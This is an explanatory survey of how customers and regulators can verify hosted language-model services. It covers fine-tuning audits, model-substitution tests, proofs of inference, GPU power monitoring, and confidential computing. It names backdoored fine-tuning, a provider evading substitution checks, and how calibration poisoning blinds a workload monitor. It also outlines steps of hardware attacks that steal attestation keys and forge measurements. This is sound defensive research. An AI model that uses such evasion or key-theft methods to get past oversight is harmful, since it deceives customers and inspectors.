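| Xia and colleagues | 7 billion for a full audit, 14 billion for exact repetition | Training 13% to 50% slower at 7 billion, plus the audit | That the checked steps match the records |
| Liao and colleagues | 13 billion | Heavy proving work, which restricts it to LoRA | That the LoRA computation is correct |
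| Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | 131 seconds of proving for the operations covered | The finished model's score |

All these models are small compared with the leading hosted ones. Even a perfect proof of the computation would not reveal a backdoor hidden in the random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers or that several parties generate them together. A customer can easily supply them by choosing the seed, the number from which the program generates all the others.

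### What a customer can check in hosted fine-tuning

In hosted fine-tuning, the customer typically uploads a file of example questions and answers, chooses a base model and perhaps sets the number of passes through the data. The provider then returns the name of a new model, which the customer can query through the API. With proprietary models such as OpenAI's, the weights never leave the provider.

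The customer can therefore test the model only by querying it. The signature backdoor would be enough to deceive the customer, so the provider would not need the more elaborate backdoors that stay hidden when the model itself is inspected. The provider could also leave the weights unchanged and alter answers as it serves them, so the customer would also need a proof that each inference ran correctly.

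A customer working alone can compare the fine-tuned model with the base model on examples it held back from training. It can also plant a harmless backdoor by adding a few training examples that pair a secret phrase with an odd answer, and then check whether the model has learned the response. vTune uses this backdoor test, but according to Jin and colleagues, it catches only a provider that skips the fine-tuning altogether.

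AFTune, the system built by Jin and colleagues, needs the provider's help. The provider publishes a hash of the base model and sends the customer hashes of intermediate results during training. Afterwards the customer picks a block, for example four layers over three steps, and a trusted execution environment at the provider repeats that part and reports only whether the results match. The weights stay secret, and the environment has to hold only one block at a time. Jin and colleagues report a modest slowdown. But AFTune accepts small rounding differences, and Xia and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider can accumulate hidden changes within such a tolerance. AFTune also checks only a sample of the training, so a single bad step may go undetected.

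A customer that needs stronger assurance can have the provider fine-tune an open model and hand over the weights. The customer can then compare the starting weights with the published ones and, if the provider also supplies checkpoints, repeat selected training steps on another company's machines.

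## Checking which model the provider runs

Customers cannot see which model answers their requests, even if they trust how the company trained the advertised one. The provider has a motive for model substitution, or serving a different, smaller or more compressed model than the one advertised. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, give the example of a provider that sells access to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights but answers with the 70-billion version, which needs far less hardware, and charges the same price. A provider may also reroute requests when the advertised model is overloaded, without telling anyone.

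### Innocent reasons for a difference

Many providers openly compress models through quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits. Cloudflare reported that storing Kimi K2.6's KV cache in 8 bits instead of 16 doubled the text that fit in memory, from about 686,000 to 1.37 million tokens. With the 16-bit cache, the servers ran out of memory before reaching 64 simultaneous requests. The 8-bit cache let them handle all 64 and cut the cost per token by roughly 30%. Cloudflare also reported that reducing GLM 5.2's weights from 8 bits to 4 shrank the model from 705 to 421 gigabytes and made it generate text 16% to 55% faster.

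The largest drop in any of Cloudflare's published benchmarks was one percentage point. Customers can use these figures to decide whether the loss is acceptable. If a provider made the same change secretly, the answers would look the same.

Bugs and settings also change answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen, so that Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts. The bug went unnoticed for weeks. The paper also cites a comparison of companies hosting Kimi K2, in which some vendors' tool use was only 61% to 72% similar to that of a reference version.

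### Testing from outside

Asking a model for its name is a poor test, because the provider can add a hidden instruction telling it to give a false one. A model can also rarely report accurately how large it is or whether it has been compressed. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish text written by compressed models from text written by the originals, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. The compressed and original models' benchmark scores were also too close to tell them apart reliably.

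Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead compare two whole sets of answers. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the API and to a trusted copy of the model. The similarity of two answers to a prompt is the share of positions where they have the same token. The test then computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the API's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

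If the same model produced both sets of answers, the MMD is close to zero. If the average similarity is 0.30 within the first set, 0.34 within the second and 0.25 between the two, the MMD is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.14. To see whether chance could explain that value, the auditor can shuffle all the answers into two random sets many times and count how often the MMD is at least 0.14.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers each, cut off at 50 tokens. The test's median power, meaning the share of altered models it catches, was 77.4% across several kinds of compression and watermarking. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 endpoints, each a Llama model hosted by one of nine companies. Eleven differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

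Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. On one task, its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. That doesn't prove that Perplexity had swapped the model, because its answers varied less than the reference answers, which a changed sampling setting could also cause. Together AI passed every test. Liang is one of its co-founders, though the paper says that no provider saw the results before publication.

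#### Substituting only some of the answers

Suppose a provider sends a share *q* of requests to a cheaper model and answers the rest honestly. The MMD is a squared distance, so it shrinks to

*q*² × (MMD for complete substitution)

while the provider keeps *q* of the savings. At *q* = 0.2, it keeps 20% of the savings and leaves 4% of the signal. Cai and colleagues tried this with 70-billion-weight Llama models and 8-bit versions of them. When a fifth of the answers came from the compressed model, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, which is also its false-alarm rate.

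They found that the test rarely caught 8-bit compression in smaller models, even without mixing. Gao and colleagues had reported good results for 8-bit compression, so the test's power seems to depend a lot on the set-up.

A provider can recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. Auditors can make this harder by using prompts from their own work. The probabilities a model assigns to its tokens are stronger evidence of its identity than the text it produces, but some companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, did not return them in March 2025.

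Work from 2026 tries to distinguish model substitution from honest differences in how providers run the same model. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that providers choose their own temperature (how random the sampling is), default instructions and software, usually without documenting them. An auditor who compares an endpoint with a single reference set-up can mistake a difference in any of these for a substituted model.

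*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test that flagged a different base model 78% of the time and a small temperature change only 8%. But it also flagged a change in reasoning effort, the amount of work a model does before answering, 61% of the time. An alarm could mean that the provider swapped the model or that it reduced the reasoning effort. A customer would want to know about either change, but only a swap means that the provider lied about the model's name.

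### Unofficial APIs

The worst results come from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 in places where the official API is unavailable or expensive. At least 187 academic papers had used these services. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three services with a fingerprinting program, which sends carefully chosen questions and matches the replies to known models. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the replies matched a different model from the one advertised. GPT-5 at two services looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and GPT-4o mini at the third looked like Qwen2.5-7B.

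When the researchers ran the program on endpoints they controlled, it wrongly flagged an endpoint running the advertised model 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 such endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so error alone is unlikely to explain the 11 mismatches. But cost-cutting doesn't explain four of them, which pointed to a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini.

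The fingerprint also missed the biggest drop in quality. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through each of the three resellers, yet the program identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. A customer who needs accurate medical answers should test those as well as the model's identity.

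### Why the same model gives different results

A customer with a copy of an open model can rarely confirm that the provider is running it by repeating a prompt on the copy and comparing the text, because rounding makes the results depend on the order in which the GPU adds numbers. That order depends partly on the batch size, which depends on how many other customers are using the server. It also varies with the type of GPU, the software and the way the provider splits the model across chips.

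Some models send each token to only a few of their sub-networks, called experts. There, other customers' tokens can affect which experts process yours.

These differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the answer. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment that sent one prompt to a Qwen model with 235 billion weights 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. Software that always adds numbers in the same order solves this on one type of hardware, but a customer comparing several providers will usually encounter several types.

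Checkers avoid this problem by running the prompt and the provider's answer through the model together in a single prefill pass, instead of generating a new answer. The model then computes every position from the provider's own text, so an early difference cannot invalidate the rest of the comparison. Prefill also processes tokens three to five times as fast as decode.

### Comparing internal values

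In Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues' *TOPLOC* (2025), the provider commits to some of the numbers inside the model:

1. Once for the prompt and then every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest values from the model's last hidden layer.
2. It packs their positions and sizes into a code of 258 bytes and supplies this with the answer.
3. The checker recomputes the same values from the text and compares them.

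The method uses the largest values because rounding affects small ones most. The checker compares each value's exponent and fraction and rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents disagree or if the fractions differ too much.

Ong and colleagues set these limits by measuring honest runs on different GPUs and with different software, in which at most 28 exponents differed. At least 67 differed when they added a hidden instruction to praise tacos, and at least 125 differed when they used a different model. They report no false positives or false negatives, but they chose the limits after seeing these measurements, which makes a perfect score easier to achieve.

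#### What a cheat can gain within the tolerance

The gap is much narrower for compression. Ong and colleagues could tell 8-bit from 16-bit calculations only by a small margin, and the test may be reliable only when the provider and checker use the same hardware. Karvonen and colleagues suggest simply accepting any difference no larger than an 8-bit cache would cause. A provider could then secretly compress its cache and pass the check. On Cloudflare's figures, that would save about 30% per token and do customers little harm, because the answers would hardly change.

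A bigger weakness is that these values don't prove which model generated the text. The provider can send the customer an answer from a small model and still pass every check by running the large model over that answer once to produce the right values. This single prefill pass costs the provider less than generating the answer with the large model.

#### Sharing the random numbers

Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, closes this gap by checking the choice of each token. Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to every candidate's score:

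chosen token = the one with the highest (score + temperature × random number)

If the provider and the checker start from the same random seed, they add the same random numbers. Suppose the checker gets totals of 5.31 for "cat", 5.30 for "dog" and 2.10 for "fish". If the provider returned "dog", its choice is only 0.01 below the highest total, and rounding could explain the difference. If it returned "fish", the gap is 3.21, which is almost certainly too large to come from rounding.

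The checker averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs. When the provider is honest, more than 98% of tokens match exactly. The method detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens but needed roughly 1,000 to 5,000 to detect an 8-bit cache. It becomes less sensitive when a wider range of setups counts as honest. When the comparison runs came from several GPU types, the basic version could not reliably detect a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 on one of the three models.

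A related method compares compressed internal values and can detect 4-bit weights from only two tokens, but like TOPLOC, it cannot show which model generated the text.

Customers of open models can already run a version of Token-DiFR without the provider's help. At temperature zero, token selection doesn't use random numbers, so the customer only has to check whether the provider picked the most likely token each time. This should catch honest mistakes, but a dishonest provider could use the real model for temperature-zero requests and a cheaper one for everything else.

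### Cryptographic proofs of inference

With a cryptographic proof, the checker needs neither the weights nor a tolerance. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without listing them. For each answer, it then proves that running those weights on the customer's prompt gives that answer.

Checking a proof can take much less work than repeating the computation. For example, a verifier can test whether A × B = C for three large matrices without multiplying A by B. The verifier picks a random list of numbers *r* and compares A × (B × *r*) with C × *r*. If C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Proof systems use similar random tests to check millions of steps at once.

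Proofs of which model a provider ran work with whole numbers, so the provider has to serve a version of the model without ordinary rounding. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, built such a version of Qwen2.5-32B. On a text benchmark, its most likely token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. Proving a sequence of 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents. For the models tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof is 134.8 mebibytes, and a single processor core can check it in 19 seconds.

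That is a large improvement on zkLLM, a 2024 system that took about 13 minutes to prove one pass through a smaller model. But each of Solberg's proofs reveals a little about the model's weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights.

Anthropic's FlashProve, also from 2026, keeps the weights secret. As Solberg describes it, FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. One H100 GPU proves about 111 tokens per second, or one 1,024-token window every nine seconds on average. By default, each proof checks only the token that follows the window. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and if the provider cuts an answer short, the proof is still valid for the shorter answer.

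One commitment to the weights can also serve at most 688,127 batches of proofs. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial APIs, removes that limit. Its prover never reads the experts that a prompt didn't use. To catch a provider using the wrong weights, it checks 123 random columns of the encoded weights, each of which misses the fraud with a probability of at most 0.55. The chance that all of them miss it is

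0.55¹²³ ≈ 2⁻¹⁰⁶

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a faster check that provides less certainty. The provider commits to every intermediate value and then reveals a few randomly chosen paths through the network. For a model with 7 billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.44 milliseconds, whereas zkLLM needed 388 seconds to produce a proof. Because the customer sees only a sample, a change confined to a small part of the calculation can go undetected.

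### Watching the electrical current

A side channel can also help a verifier. Governments that agree to limit AI training would need to know whether a data centre that claims to be serving a model is secretly training one. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around an H200 GPU's power supply. From five seconds of current measurements, they could tell training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models that were not in their classifier's training data.

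In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested whether a GPU's supply current looks like the work the operator has declared. The verifier records the current while the GPU reads prompts, writes answers and sits idle, and later raises an alarm if the current looks like none of these. This requires no examples of cheating. The check flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows of training, including training disguised in five ways. In continuous monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours, though only about half an hour of that was inference and the rest was idle.

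The weak point is the original recording. If the verifier forgets to record one kind of permitted work, the alarm usually goes off whenever the GPU does that work, so the mistake is easy to notice. An operator who secretly trains during the recording does more damage. The alarm threshold is the score that 5% of the calibration windows exceed. Kimpson added 18 windows of training to 340 honest ones, just over 5% of the total, which raised the threshold so far that the check missed all of the hardest hidden training. There were no extra false alarms to warn the verifier. Inspectors therefore have to supervise the recording and later test the monitor with their own training runs, disguised as well as a cheat might manage.

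Kimpson tested a single GPU running a model of 168 million weights, which is tiny by today's standards. Nobody in these studies tried to tell a large language model from a cheaper substitute by the electric current the hardware draws, so the method does not yet help an API customer.

### What each check requires

| Method | What it detects | Cost | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | A different pattern of answers, if the provider substitutes most of them | Under $1 per audit in 2024 | Nobody, but the auditor needs a trusted source of answers |
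| TOPLOC | A different model, hidden instructions or, less reliably, compression | 258 bytes per 32 tokens and a prefill pass | The provider; the checker needs the weights |
| Token-DiFR | Compression, wrong settings and sampling bugs | A prefill pass over hundreds or thousands of tokens | The provider, except at temperature zero; the checker needs the weights |
| Sable | Any departure from the whole-number model | 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens | The provider, which must serve that version |
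| FlashProve | Wrong weights or a wrong next token | About nine seconds of GPU time per 1,024-token window | The provider, which can keep its weights secret |
| GPU current | Work unlike what the operator declared | A probe and supervised recordings | The operator, while the verifier makes the recordings |

Customers of closed models have the fewest options. They can compare a reseller with the official API, as Zhang and colleagues did, or compare the official API's current answers with its earlier ones to detect changes. A proof such as FlashProve's, or attestation (a signed statement from the hardware about the software it is running), could show that the same weights answered every request. The customer would still have to trust the company's claim that those weights are the advertised model, because outsiders can recompute the commitment only for open models.

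## Keeping data secret from the provider

A proof such as FlashProve can show which weights produced an answer, but the provider still sees the prompt. Once TLS ends at the service's entry point, the prompt, the KV cache and the answer are in memory that the provider's administrators control, and the provider can log any of them. Most customers rely on a promise that the provider will delete those logs. Confidential computing uses hardware to block the provider's access to the data, and some cryptographic methods let a server compute on data it cannot read.

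### Deletion promises and court orders

OpenAI deletes API prompts and answers from its logs after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them, according to its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). Business customers can sign up for zero data retention, under which OpenAI never logs their prompts or answers. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days on every platform that offers those models, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026).

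Anthropic keeps this record to look for misuse, which may be visible only across many requests. Both companies have since begun to stop holding the record themselves. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a system that puts the data in cloud storage the customer controls. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), the customer also holds the keys and receives warnings directly from automated monitoring. The system entered public beta in November, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

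OpenAI announced a similar system in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Its staff learn only the type and severity of possible misuse that the software detects. The one exception to zero retention is images that OpenAI's systems flag as possible child sexual abuse, which the company keeps and has staff review.

A court can order a provider to keep data it promised to delete. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers, a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered consumer ChatGPT accounts and most API customers, including chats that users had deleted. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero retention.

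The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended this duty for new data from 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to dozens of websites the publishers had named.

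In a separate order, the court told OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that the court refused to reconsider in December. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded those of business and API customers.

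The preservation order did not affect customers with zero retention because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve. But OpenAI still had the technical ability to start logging their prompts, and these customers would have had no way to notice.

### How confidential computing works

Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, points out that companies have long encrypted data on disks and networks, but that a prompt is readable in memory while a model processes it. Confidential computing encrypts the memory too and keeps the key inside the processor. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the main versions for servers, create a trusted execution environment around a whole virtual machine and protect it from the hypervisor. A customer uses one as follows:

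1. **Encrypted memory.** The processor creates a key for the virtual machine and never reveals it. It encrypts data on the way out to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back, so an administrator who copies the memory gets scrambled data.
2. **Measurement.** As the virtual machine starts, trusted firmware computes a hash of its initial memory, one page at a time. A single changed byte gives a different final result:

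   new measurement = H(old measurement, page address, page contents)

3. **Attestation.** The software in the virtual machine creates a pair of encryption keys. The processor then signs a report that contains the measurement, the firmware version, the public key and a random number from the customer. Intel or AMD has certified that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.
4. **Check.** The customer's program verifies the signature and the random number, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report. It compares the measurement with the value for software that the customer trusts.
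5. **Key release.** If everything matches, the program encrypts the prompt so that only this virtual machine can read it.

A model's owner can protect its weights on rented machines by encrypting them and going through the same steps before releasing the key. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes this use and the protection of prompts.

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is harmless. If the approved program writes prompts to a log, the check still succeeds. But unlike a promise alone, attestation lets customers detect when the provider changes the program. If a court ordered a provider to start keeping prompts, the provider would have to install different software, which would change the measurement, and client software that checks the measurement would refuse to connect.

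#### Adding the GPU

NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have had a confidential mode since the H100. The GPU signs its own attestation and exchanges only encrypted data with the CPU.

Confidential computing can slow inference very little. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared the same work on B200 GPUs with and without Intel TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode. Inference lost about 1% to 3% of its throughput with careful configuration and 30% to 40% with standard serving software, a larger loss that they attribute to avoidable settings. They work for Confidential.ai, which gives them a reason to favour the technology, but they report the large slowdown as well as the small one.

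Part of the slowdown is a fixed delay each time the processor gives the GPU work. A total delay of 0.3 milliseconds per decode step would add 3% to a 10-millisecond step but only 1% to a 30-millisecond step that serves a larger batch. The other part grows with the amount of data GPUs send each other over NVLink, because they have to encrypt it. A model spread across many GPUs therefore tends to slow down more.

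*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a fairly steady loss of throughput in confidential mode on the older H100. The larger of the two models tested also reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests than in ordinary mode, so a provider would need some spare capacity.

These losses are far smaller than the roughly 17-fold saving from batching, which confidential mode preserves. But customers in the same batch share one protected machine, and its memory encryption does not separate them from each other.

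### What outsiders can verify

Apple, Google and Meta run private AI services of this kind. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, their users still have to trust the hardware maker, the companies that relay the traffic and the systems that monitor for abuse.

| Service | Who makes the protected chips | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Apple | The software images Apple publishes; an Apple device sends data only to servers running software in a public log |
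| Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp | AMD and NVIDIA | Attestations, compared with measurements in a log that another company runs |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Google, with AMD for part of the system | At its launch in 2025, a technical description and a security firm's review |
| OpenAI's Private Inference | Not announced at launch | Attestations, for the few customers in the test |
| NEAR AI and Phala | Intel and NVIDIA | Attestations and open source code |

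Apple lets outsiders inspect the most software, but it also makes the chips and runs the servers, so no independent company vouches for the hardware. Meta relies on outside chip makers to vouch for its hardware, and they have no obvious interest in WhatsApp messages.

OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers on 25 November 2026. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that prompts and answers stay encrypted inside attested hardware, and that OpenAI is still adding capacity and has given no date for a general release. Cohere, a Canadian model developer, added confidential computing to its Model Vault service in September. Kerner writes that Cohere plans to publish the complete serving software so that auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or leak data.

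#### Gaps around the protected machine

The smaller services have had the most public scrutiny, which has revealed serious problems. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how volunteers collect a service's attestations, compare them with the published code and look for anything the operator could change without affecting the measurement.

Phala sells only private inference. In November 2026, the relay OpenRouter disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, after the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and caught someone using them. According to Miller, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the intruder also got through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected machine. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day but sent none after 11 November.

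The intruder was able to exploit SGLang at NEAR AI in November partly because NEAR AI had never set a password for SGLang's administrative functions. The company teemoon, which reviews NEAR AI's software images, had reported the missing password in August but overlooked the faulty proxy that let the intruder reach those functions.

Venice, a reseller, advertises end-to-end encryption, but the key for encrypting the answer was sent outside the encrypted part of the request. Venice's server rewrote the key field in every request, so an insider could have substituted a different key and read the answers. KTibow, the researcher who found the flaw, said an insider could also insert an instruction to repeat the whole conversation. Four earlier volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, had missed the flaw. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this software and no bug bounty that covers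 the private inference services.

SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. A customer's program can verify a genuine server and still end up encrypting its data to a compromised machine elsewhere, because the attestation shows what software is running but not where. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. Meta's Private Processing was among the affected systems.

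### Attacks on the memory chips

To read or change encrypted memory from outside the processor, researchers use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. They have built four such attacks since 2025:

| Attack | Type of memory | Cost of equipment | What the researchers read or forged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | $50 | Secrets in protected memory |
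| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Up to $1,000 | An Intel SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys and a signing key from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Memory of a TDX virtual machine and a forged measurement |

All of them require control of the server's software, and someone must also open the server and install the device. SGX is an older Intel technology that protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines.

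#### Reading a key through the encryption

Battering RAM and TEE.fail both exploit the way the processor encrypts memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the encrypted value depends only on the key, the address and the data, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same value. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), it could protect only 512 megabytes, whereas the server version covers a terabyte.

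Chuang and colleagues used this repetition to steal the key that signs attestations. To sign, the processor picks a secret random number *k* and uses it a few bits at a time to look up entries in a table. Suppose it takes four bits at a time:

1. The program fills the table with 16 entries, and the attacker records the encrypted form of each as it crosses the memory bus.
2. For the first four bits of *k*, the program fetches one entry.
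3. The attacker compares the encrypted data with the 16 recorded forms. A match with entry 11, for example, means that the bits are 1011.
4. After 64 lookups, the attacker knows all 256 bits of *k*.

A signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*. With the hash *h* of the signed message and a public constant *n*, the attacker can now compute the private key:

private key = (*s* × *k* − *h*) / *r* modulo *n*

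Earlier estimates put the cost of watching a memory bus at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues did it with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron. The attack needs only one signature and takes about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

With the key, the researchers could sign a report for any software on any computer, and Intel's system rated the forged report as fully up to date. They could also present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They ran a chatbot's web interface without any protection, and it passed both the Intel and NVIDIA checks.

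A stolen key endangers customers beyond those on the machine it came from. The test-equipment maker Keysight (2025) notes that each chip has its own key, but customers cannot tell whether a report was signed with a stolen one. An attacker can therefore extract the key from one server in private and use it against customers who accept reports from any genuine chip.

#### Making the processor read old data

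Server memory encryption has no freshness check, so the processor can't tell whether data is current. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits this without reading the encrypted traffic. Its interposer causes an error in a write command and then blocks the error signal. The memory module discards the write, and the processor later decrypts the old data normally.

On Intel TDX, this is enough to take over the page tables that decide which memory a virtual machine may reach:

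1. The attacker leaves chosen data in a page of memory.
2. The hypervisor, which the attacker controls, assigns that page to the attacker's virtual machine as a new page table, and Intel's firmware writes empty entries to it.
3. The interposer drops those writes, so the firmware treats the attacker's data as a valid page table.
4. The attacker's virtual machine can now reach any address in the server's memory.

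The researchers then corrupted the settings of a victim's virtual machine. Each attempt had a 50% chance of switching on debug mode, which let them copy the victim's memory in readable form. Afterwards they restored the original settings, and the victim's attestation looked normal.

They could also make a backdoored virtual machine of their own pass as a trusted one by overwriting its measurement. TDX's optional stricter mode protects existing virtual machines from the first attack but doesn't prevent this forgery, so a customer who insists on that mode could still send a prompt to a backdoored machine. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first active interposer attack on DDR5, the memory in current cloud servers.

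### Attacks that need no visit to the server

Other attacks from 2026 need only control of the host's software, which any cloud provider has. Confidential computing is meant to protect data even from someone with that control.

AMD's SEV-SNP keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory, and a security processor initialises it. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that redirects that processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls. The processor's checks succeed, but the real table stays uninitialised. A malicious hypervisor can then read and change protected memory and forge attestations.

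*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracts the secret seed from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Each key also depends on the firmware version, but someone with the seed can compute the key for the newest version and sign as if the chip were fully patched. *SKYFALL* recovers data of protected virtual machines from traces in an AMD processor's cache.

TDXRay recovers prompts from inside an Intel TDX virtual machine without decrypting anything. Before a model processes a prompt, a program called the tokenizer looks up each piece of text in a large table. The attacker first sends its own prompts to learn where each entry is, then uses its control over memory pages and the processor's cache to see which entries the tokenizer reads for a victim's prompt. *OTRO* (2026), which tests ways to make the lookups the same for every input, reports that the recovered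 prompts were over 90% similar to the originals.

### What the chip makers' reply leaves

AMD and Intel do not promise that their products will withstand physical attacks. AMD's notice *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives this as the reason for planning no fix, and Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025) also excludes physical attacks. SecurityWeek reports that both companies said the same about Battering RAM. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a software update cannot change the memory encryption in existing processors. AMD also excludes some software attacks, and its notice *TDXRay* treats the methods in the paper of that name as known behaviour outside the threat model.

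Excluding physical attacks is reasonable if the customer fears hackers or other tenants, who can't get into a guarded data centre, but much less so if the customer wants protection from the provider. De Meulemeester and colleagues list technicians, tampering during delivery and compulsion by governments as ways to get an interposer into a server, and the owner of the building controls who goes in.

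Some customers now require proof of location. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes showing that a protected machine runs in a known data centre, and Intel says that owners can use their machines' certificates to show which ones they control. A customer can also accept only chips on an approved list, so that a key stolen from any other chip is useless. These measures help against an anonymous operator with a server at home, but not against the company that runs the approved data centre.

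The protection is more useful when a model developer rents confidential servers from a separate cloud company. The developer's staff then can't easily reach the hardware, and the cloud company has less reason to want the prompts. Apple and Google, by contrast, control the servers themselves while also wanting the customer's trust.

Confidential computing still makes it harder for such a company to read data secretly. Without it, an administrator can switch on a log, whereas with it, if the software and firmware are sound, someone has to go to the server with $159 worth of parts, and others may notice. That protection is worth a slowdown of a few percent, but it is much weaker than end-to-end encryption, in which the company in the middle holds no key that could be stolen. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) makes this objection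 to AI features in encrypted messaging apps.

### Computing on encrypted data

With fully homomorphic encryption, the customer encrypts a prompt, the provider runs the model on the encrypted prompt, and only the customer can decrypt the result. The customer therefore doesn't need a chip maker to vouch for the provider's hardware.

A toy version shows how this is possible. The customer's secret is a large number *p*. To encrypt a message *m* below 100, the customer picks random whole numbers *q* and *r*:

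encrypted number = *p* × *q* + 100 × *r* + *m*

To decrypt, the customer divides by *p*, keeps the remainder, and takes its last two digits. If *p* is 100,003, the customer can encrypt 3 as 5,700,374 (*q* = 57, *r* = 2) and 4 as 8,100,347 (*q* = 81, *r* = 1). The provider, who doesn't know *p*, adds them and gets 13,800,721. Dividing this by *p* leaves a remainder of 307, which decrypts to 7. If the provider multiplies the two ciphertexts instead, the remainder is 203 × 104 = 21,112, which decrypts to 12.

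The random part grew from 2 and 1 to 211 in a single multiplication. When the remainder would exceed *p*, decryption gives a wrong result, so real systems repeatedly refresh their encrypted numbers, which takes a lot of computation. A language model also uses functions that additions and multiplications can only approximate. According to *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026), much of the efficiency depends on how the system packs many values into each encrypted number, because rearranging them between operations takes more computation.

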